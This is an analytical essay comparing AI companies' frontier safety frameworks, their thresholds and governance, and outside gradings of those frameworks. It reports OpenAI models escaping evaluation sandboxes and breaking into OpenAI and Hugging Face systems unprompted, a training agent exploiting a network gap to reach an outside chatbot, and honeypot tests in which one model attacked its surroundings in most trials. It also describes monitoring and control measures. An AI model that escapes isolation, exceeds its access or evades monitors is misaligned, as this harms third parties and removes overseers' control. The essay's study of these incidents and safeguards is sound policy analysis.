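OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds for the three areas that meet its criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It keeps five more in a lower tier called Research Categories, which it studies without setting these thresholds. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense in a framework that relies on test results, but it means that a serious danger can stay in the lower tier because nobody has worked out how to test for it.

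Version 1 also tracked persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025, saying that its risks did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. The company now deals with persuasion through its published rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

Mowshowitz rejects this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Version 1 defined Critical persuasion as the ability to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. He argues that society could not defend itself against a model with that ability even with warning, and that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. OpenAI's reason is fair for ordinary online influence campaigns, which rarely come near a standard of thousands of deaths. But it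 doesn't explain why persuasion is also missing from the Research Categories, which OpenAI created for capabilities that fail the five tests but might still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, does include harmful manipulation.

### High and Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it would create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. The entries below summarize OpenAI's definitions.

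| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or uses connected equipment to make a regulated or new biological threat with no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits with no human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
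| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks), sustained for several months |

Before OpenAI deploys a High model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect the model against theft during development. The details differ by category. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI needs protections against misuse before an external release. Before it uses a High cybersecurity model internally on a large scale, it also needs protections against the model's own misbehaviour. For self-improvement, the table of requirements lists only security controls.

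A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Version 2 doesn't define which safeguards would be sufficient. Under each of its three Critical entries, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

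Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, praised the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he thought the framework wasn't much of a commitment, because it didn't state how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. He also worried about the cybersecurity thresholds, because only that category triggered protections against misalignment. These parts of the framework came under strain a year later.

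### Who decides

OpenAI first runs automated tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse a request, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The company treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Staff collect the scores in a Capabilities Report and write a Safeguards Report on how harm could still occur, how well each protection works and how much risk remains.

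Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for deeper study, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory trials. It then recommends whether to deploy the model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and appoints the group's members for one-year terms. That person can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

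The chief executive can also amend the framework, including its thresholds, unless the board steps in, whereas Anthropic needs its board's approval for amendments. This arrangement lets OpenAI respond quickly to a sudden danger, but it also means that the person responsible for the company's commercial success decides when a product is safe enough to sell.

OpenAI's staffing for this process is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement reported to its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff now handle the different risks separately. Specialists may well know their own field better, but the Hugging Face incident did not fit neatly into one field.

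### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It justifies this by marginal risk, arguing that a rival's unprotected model raises the overall danger whatever OpenAI does.

The company must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards in that area only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

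*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), a press report from the day of publication, described the clause as a sign of growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. The usual objection to marginal risk still applies despite the conditions, because a company that only has to stay ahead of its least careful rival takes its standard from that rival. If several companies each relax their safeguards after concluding that doing so adds little risk, the combined risk could be large. OpenAI would make all these judgments under its ordinary procedure, without the special approval that Anthropic requires from its board and Trust.

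Still, the clause is better than a silent exception. A company under pressure might lower its safeguards without any such rule, and OpenAI has at least promised to admit doing so and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The framework is weaker where it lets the Safety Advisory Group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when assessing any deployment, because OpenAI has not committed to telling the public how much this affected the decision.

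OpenAI did not invoke the clause for Astra. In its three statements on the model in August and September 2026, it argued that its safeguards were sufficient and did not cite competitors' actions as a justification.

### The Hugging Face incident

A month before the Astra announcement, some of OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them during internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running the evaluations with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. California later sued OpenAI over the incident.

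A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, similar in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Astra was not involved.

The framework had already described this kind of danger. Its entry for High cyber capability warns that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 Sol that rating, and the framework's security appendix calls for isolated workloads and divided networks. But most of the formal reviews happen before deployment. Deploying an agent internally counts if the agent substantially advances the frontier, and OpenAI can choose to review a model during development if its forecasts justify that. A research model under test, with no release planned, could easily fall outside the usual process.

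The framework's testing method also adds to the danger. To learn what an attacker could do with a model, OpenAI removes the model's refusals and gives it good tools, so it may be at its most dangerous during the assessment. OpenAI says retrospective tests suggest that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had better safeguards on its customers' use of the models than on its own research.

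In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nobody was monitoring the model because the company had underestimated its abilities. This is the known weak point of if-then commitments, which depend on the developer recognising a capability in time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a similar limit on 20 July. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access.

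### The Astra determination

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company didn't publish test scores at that point or name the people who made the judgment. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group assesses the capability and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions, but none of the three Astra statements describes the group's advice.

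OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

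OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and feedback, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of models with tools.

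In the new monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it watches, which is a substantial amount for a company short of computing power.

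Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, justified the slowdown by saying that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Fortune (2026) described the slowdown as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. It also reported that Pachocki had called for tools to coordinate such pacing between companies and countries.

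The framework was only partly responsible for the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) explains that the two-week stop followed the Hugging Face break-in and was meant to strengthen the training systems. The Astra finding then added requirements and kept more work on hold. OpenAI might have slowed down less without the break-in.

#### How OpenAI settled the question

OpenAI decided in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol with far less output, and used two previously unknown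 flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

The threshold refers to unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI described successful attacks on a small number. OpenAI either had more evidence than it published or read the threshold cautiously. Caution was right, given what Astra had already done.

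In the same announcement, OpenAI said that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, so it publicly classed Astra as Critical and cleared it for release at the same time. It had restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra four days earlier, on 28 August.

Whether this complied with the order to halt development depends on how strictly one reads the order. OpenAI can argue that it specified stricter controls as soon as it suspected Critical capability, and that it stopped the work that failed to meet them. A stricter reader would answer that OpenAI never published a Critical standard that outsiders could compare with those controls. OpenAI also had not updated the framework before reaching this level, though it had said it expected to. The order's wording is loose enough to allow OpenAI's reading, which is a weakness in a rule for the most dangerous models. OpenAI did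 accept a real setback by delaying work, but it also decided how much delay the rule required.

The evidence for the safeguards came largely from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, so the company also relies on classifiers and investigations of suspicious accounts. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests for the behaviour that had caused the break-in. These gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra never did, though this result can't rule out other kinds of failure.

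OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most advanced hacking capabilities. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix flaws in their systems before attackers found them. The company warned ordinary users that its monitors might also interrupt harmless tasks.

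### After the release decision

On 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in training exploited a gap in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If OpenAI classed this as one of its most serious alerts, it took much longer than the 30 minutes it had set for them in August. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

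In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It should help once someone has decided to stop a model. On 20 September, most of the delay came after a person had started to investigate, and Control Room won't necessarily shorten that kind of delay.

OpenAI has meanwhile moved away from treating release as the main point of control. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because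 it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. These changes address the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. But in late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its training rules, and until it finishes, version 2 won't describe what the company now requires of itself.

### Who outside OpenAI had a say

Outsiders had little formal influence over the Astra decision. OpenAI said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test the model. It also used external testers to attack the safeguards. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. Under the framework, OpenAI brings in third parties when it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available, and nobody outside the company has to approve a launch. Coulton, in *OpenAI* (2025),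 reported plans for a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, but OpenAI's Astra statements do not mention it.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced that outside researchers from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Researchers on site can see problems that a published summary would leave out, but the arrangement began two and a half months after OpenAI had cleared Astra for release.

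The public learned of the possible Critical finding within a day, which is unusually fast. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results and the reasons for its deployment decisions, sometimes with redactions, but it does not promise to consult the public about the thresholds or how much risk is acceptable. It has separately experimented with public input on how its models behave.

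## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and a comparison of company thresholds

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, assigns the decision about whether a model is safe to release to "the appropriate governance function", without naming a person or committee. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive makes or shares that decision. Google also ties some of its security goals to what other developers do and defines dangerous abilities differently from its competitors.

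Google DeepMind adopted its first framework in May 2024. The current one, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Google still called it the latest version in August, and in October Google applied the same categories to Gemini 4 Argon.

### Critical and tracked levels

Google's main thresholds are its Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one when, without safeguards, it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to such harm and determines the minimum capabilities it would need for one of them. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI that speeds up or automates AI research.

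*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the manipulation level five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, so the two companies disagree about whether this risk belongs in a safety framework. A model reaches the level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways that can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory.

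Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". One level covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second level if it understands its surroundings and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

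Google tests each new frontier model before its first release outside the company, though it can exempt small releases to trusted testers. It tests later versions again if they seem to have gained enough ability to change the earlier conclusion. Each critical level has an alert threshold slightly below it, which should give warning before a model reaches that level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google writes a response plan. The plan usually involves more safeguards, but if Google thinks the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

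Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, shows how much judgment this takes. Some of the experts who tested the model got accurate, usable information for every stage of both weapons scenarios they tried, which set off the alert for the critical level. Google decided that the model had not reached that level, because average scores were modest and experts had to steer it to get certain details. The need for steering is a fair reason, since an attacker with few resources may have no expert to do it. Google also ruled out the lower, tracked level with "reasonable confidence". That new level is supposed to catch danger earlier, but in this case the only warning came from the alert for the critical level, partly because Google sets alert thresholds only for critical levels.

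### Security and acceptable risk

Google borrows its security levels from RAND's scale. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These protections include background checks and a round-the-clock search for intruders. Google recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate a research team.

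Google says the whole frontier field must adopt level 4. It believes all its recommended levels will be "of limited social utility" unless every frontier developer applies them, because a thief who cannot get at Google's model could steal an equally capable one from a company with weaker security. This argument is good when several companies have similar models, but much weaker when Google is ahead, because the thief then has no equivalent to steal elsewhere.

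The recommended security levels do not bind Google either. It can accept a lower level if it judges the protection adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same degree. If every developer settled for matching the others, none would have to reach the recommended level. Google can also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

Before it releases a model that has reached a misuse level, Google must judge that the residual risk is acceptable. It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted such misuse, and what other publicly available models can do. Considering other models lets Google rely on marginal risk, without the special approval that Anthropic requires or the public acknowledgement that OpenAI promises.

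A model past a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. For misuse, Google requires one only before an external release. A model with dangerous hacking ability that was still in internal testing, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, would not need a safety case under the misuse rules. For AI research, Google also requires one for high-risk internal uses, such as letting a model automate that research.

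Google gives no probability or number of deaths at which a risk becomes unacceptable. It concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation".

### Who judges, and who hears about it

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary written in a personal capacity by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the tracked levels and the stronger security. It mainly criticizes Google for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. The commentary also describes the stealth level as vague, though it is arguably the most important new level, and raises the question of what separates significant harm from severe harm.

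Anthropic and OpenAI also rely on internal judgment, but they name the people responsible. If Google accepted a risk it should have refused, outsiders could not tell from its framework who made the mistake.

Google "aims" to share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This provision doesn't apply if Google believes its safeguards have dealt with the danger. Google involves outside experts where it thinks that appropriate, and gives the public no part in setting or approving the levels.

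In practice, Google has gone further than its framework required. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent external tests for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks. Google also withheld Argon from the general public at first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

### Meta's and xAI's frameworks

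Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta bases its thresholds on threat scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how someone could cause a catastrophe. In the first version, which METR quotes, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario. It now asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. The new test is stricter because a model can contribute substantially to an attack that was already possible without it.

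Meta loosened the wording elsewhere. It used to say it would "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk. The matching sentence in version 2 leaves out those words and refers only to a table of measures. Meta does say it would develop or deploy such a model when safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated".

Meta is clearer than Google about who decides. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model's risk level, and the Chief AI Officer approves deployment. Employees can report breaches anonymously, but the reports go to the same two officials who make these decisions, as well as to an internal governance team.

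xAI, which makes the Grok models, used to set numeric limits. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records two of them. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on an internal test that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

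Both numbers measure how a model behaves, whereas the other companies' thresholds describe what it can do. The first test would pass a model that knew how to make a weapon but nearly always refused to explain, and would fail a harmless model that answered everything. The first limit also protected less against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but attackers do rephrase their questions. A model that lied in 49 percent of cases would have met the second limit.

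Still, people could argue about these numbers because xAI had stated them. The company's December 2025 framework still promised "quantitative thresholds" (xAI, 2025). The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 gives no number in its rules for accepting risk (xAI, 2026). xAI will proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a margin of safety, after considering the scale and probability of harm and the strength of its safeguards. The document mentions risk tiers for each category but does not define them.

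### Two thresholds at five companies

The entries below summarize how the companies currently define dangerous help with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI also have higher levels for novel weapons.

| Company | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | Keep or improve present protections; assess the risk in public reports |
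| OpenAI (High) | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm before external release; protection against theft during development |
| Google DeepMind (critical level) | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | Safety case and internal approval before external release; Security Level 2+ or protection judged adequate |
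| Meta | Substantially contributes to a scenario that could produce a catastrophic chemical or biological outcome | Develop or deploy when safeguards are in place and validated |
| xAI | No defined capability level; an overall judgment of whether the risk is acceptable | Refusal training and filters; proceed only if the risk is acceptable |

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, found that most companies' biological thresholds were slight variations on one idea. A model reaches the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. Companies' threshold definitions for automated AI research vary much more.

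| Company | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could replace all its research staff at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles, or is expected to, with automation as a substantial cause | Security projects, records of AI development, alignment assessments and reports; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI (High) | Helps as much as a very capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
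| OpenAI (Critical) | Fully automates research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Google DeepMind (acceleration) | Has been used to speed up AI development, with progress substantially faster than historical rates | Security Level 3 or protection judged adequate; safety case before external or high-risk internal use |
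| Google DeepMind (automation) | Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | The same, but with Security Level 4 recommended for the whole field |
| Meta | Not a separate risk domain; loss of control is the nearest | Safeguards if the model substantially contributes to a catastrophic scenario |
| xAI | Not a separate risk domain; loss of control is the nearest | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable |

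### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a developer has just trained a model. Tests show that it could do the work of the company's entire research staff to about the same standard, at four times the cost. Nobody has used it for research yet. The model can also help a science graduate make a known chemical weapon that could kill several dozen people, but not thousands.

The model has crossed Anthropic's research threshold, because four times the cost is within the limit of five. It has reached neither of Google's research levels, because it costs too much for the automation level and the acceleration level applies only to models that people have already used to speed up AI development. It meets OpenAI's High threshold but not its Critical one, since it is not superhuman and has not greatly sped up the development of a generation of models. Meta and xAI would have to decide whether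 it created a loss-of-control risk.

The companies split differently on the chemical weapon. The model fits the wording of OpenAI's High threshold, which refers to a "known" threat, although OpenAI could object that its framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. The model probably reaches Google's tracked level but not its critical one, depending on what Google means by "severe". It falls short of Anthropic's threshold if a few dozen deaths do not count as a catastrophe. Whether it reaches Meta's threshold depends on the same question, and the result under xAI's framework depends on the company's overall judgment.

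The required responses also differ. Anthropic, whose research threshold is the easiest for this model to cross, would have to publish more reports and do more security work but would have no general duty to delay. OpenAI's requirement to halt is much stronger, but it applies only at a level the model has not reached. If running costs later fell by three quarters, the model would also cross Google's automation threshold, even though its abilities had not changed.

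In October 2026, Google reported that it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. In November, Anthropic declared that it had met its own research threshold. Both could be right, because Google's acceleration level requires a speed-up that has already happened, while Anthropic's threshold also covers one that the company expects. Readers cannot tell from the two announcements how much of the difference comes from the companies' progress and how much from their definitions.

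### Should the thresholds be the same?

Separate definitions make it hard to compare companies and undermine promises that depend on rivals. Anthropic's conditional promise to delay, OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals and Google's allowance for other public models all require a company to judge its rivals by a standard those rivals may not test against or report on. The companies say that safety is a collective problem, but they have no common measure of when that problem has become urgent.

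Letting each company define its own thresholds also gives commercial incentives more influence, because a company can choose a threshold that its models are unlikely to meet soon.

The argument for letting companies set different thresholds is that nobody yet knows which ones work. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, prefers verbal thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. If every company had adopted xAI's limit of 1 in 20, all of them would have measured refusals and could have missed growing abilities. A common threshold could also be only as strict as the least willing company would accept. Separate frameworks let Google try tracked levels, which other companies can copy if they prove useful.

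This is a good argument against fixing every test and safeguard now. But companies can learn from each other's thresholds only if they can compare the results, and many current definitions make that difficult. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises companies for relying on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that uses such a definition can't easily discover that its threshold is in the wrong place.

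The case for a common definition is stronger for biological weapons than for automated research, because most companies already ask nearly the same question about biological weapons. They could agree on a minimum threshold and remain free to set stricter ones or use different tests. Companies may need to experiment more with definitions for automated research before agreeing on one. Until then, every company could report both what it would cost to replace its researchers with AI and how much faster its models are improving, regardless of which measure its threshold uses.

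## What outside reviews found about company frameworks

A safety framework can fail because the company promises too little in it or doesn't follow it. Outside reviewers have mostly studied the first problem, since anyone can grade a published framework, but checking whether staff follow it usually requires access to the company. Reviewers have given the published frameworks low grades, but they know much less about compliance, and some of the most specific evidence on it comes from a company's review of itself.

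### Grading the texts

The most detailed grades come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Its paper *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, setting and measuring acceptable risk, reducing risk, and governance. A framework gets 0 percent on any criterion it never mentions, and a firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something.

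Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers chose a demanding standard, and such a young industry would be expected to score badly against practices that airlines developed over decades. Comparing the companies with each other is more informative. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

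The gap is widest in governance, where a framework combining the best provisions would score 75 percent and the median score is 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies can't blame immature science for lacking them. Yet only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Google DeepMind scored 12 percent on governance. Its second framework named three councils that took part in decisions, but the third replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function", which the current version still uses.

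Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. OpenAI's first framework did include a programme for finding new categories of risk. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent, because companies mostly described research they were doing or hoped to do. Perhaps nobody yet knows which measures would work, but a company could still say what it will do if a model needs the research before it is finished.

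For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is safety frameworks. The experts used evidence that the institute had collected up to 3 June, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3. The weakest area was existential safety, which includes companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company got more than a D+ in it.

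When grading the frameworks themselves, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks. The entries below compare their results for the five companies that both graded.

| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
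| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Anthropic's grade rose between the two editions of the index, although the company dropped its promise to pause on its own during that time. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the panel found Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited its provisions for external review, which probably explains the higher grade. The panel also gained a new member, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor affected the grade. A better grade in this index doesn't mean that a company has promised to do more when a model becomes dangerous.

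### What graders bring to the scores

SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the institute's panel rated Meta lower in both editions. SaferAI counted only what a framework commits the company to. Meta's framework had fuller threat scenarios and firmer plans for monitoring released models, while Google's used more optional wording. SaferAI's ratings therefore depend on the quality of the document, however careful or careless the company's staff are. SaferAI acknowledges this, and also that it gives credit for having a threshold without judging whether the threshold is too high.

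Graders also decide which risks belong in a framework. METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular fields of use instead of focusing only on catastrophes. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it says research on the likelihood of such harms is still methodologically immature. SaferAI gave Cohere no more than 10 percent for justifying its exclusions. A reviewer who shared Cohere's doubts might have given it a higher score.

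Neither organisation is neutral. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which then came third with 24 percent. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for favouritism. The Future of Life Institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several prominent members of the institute's panel share those concerns. The institute's index also counts whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company with good safety practices could still reject that call.

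Mistral, which came last in the index, told Axios that the method penalises open models. It said that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Mistral has a point, because many of the indicators assume that the developer keeps control of its model after release. But this doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised at Seoul, since Meta has published one that covers open releases.

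Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey in 2026. xAI, which had answered the previous edition, did not. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. That is plausible, since a safety team can use a bad grade to argue for more resources, but Tegmark has an interest in believing it.

### Whether companies keep their promises

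The broadest study of compliance covers an earlier set of promises, eight voluntary commitments that fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023, including testing models for dangers, protecting their weights and reporting what they can do. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent.

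Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and eleven scores of zero. Public evidence is also least informative here, because describing defences in detail may help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a zero means that the researchers found no adequate published proof, and the company may still have met the commitment. High scores can also mislead, because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images.

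Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of 480 judgments, or 76 percent, before the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording, such as a promise to "empower" trust and safety teams. If two readers of the same documents disagree on about a quarter of the judgments, a company can easily claim to have kept a promise that its critics think it broke. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been fulfilled, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

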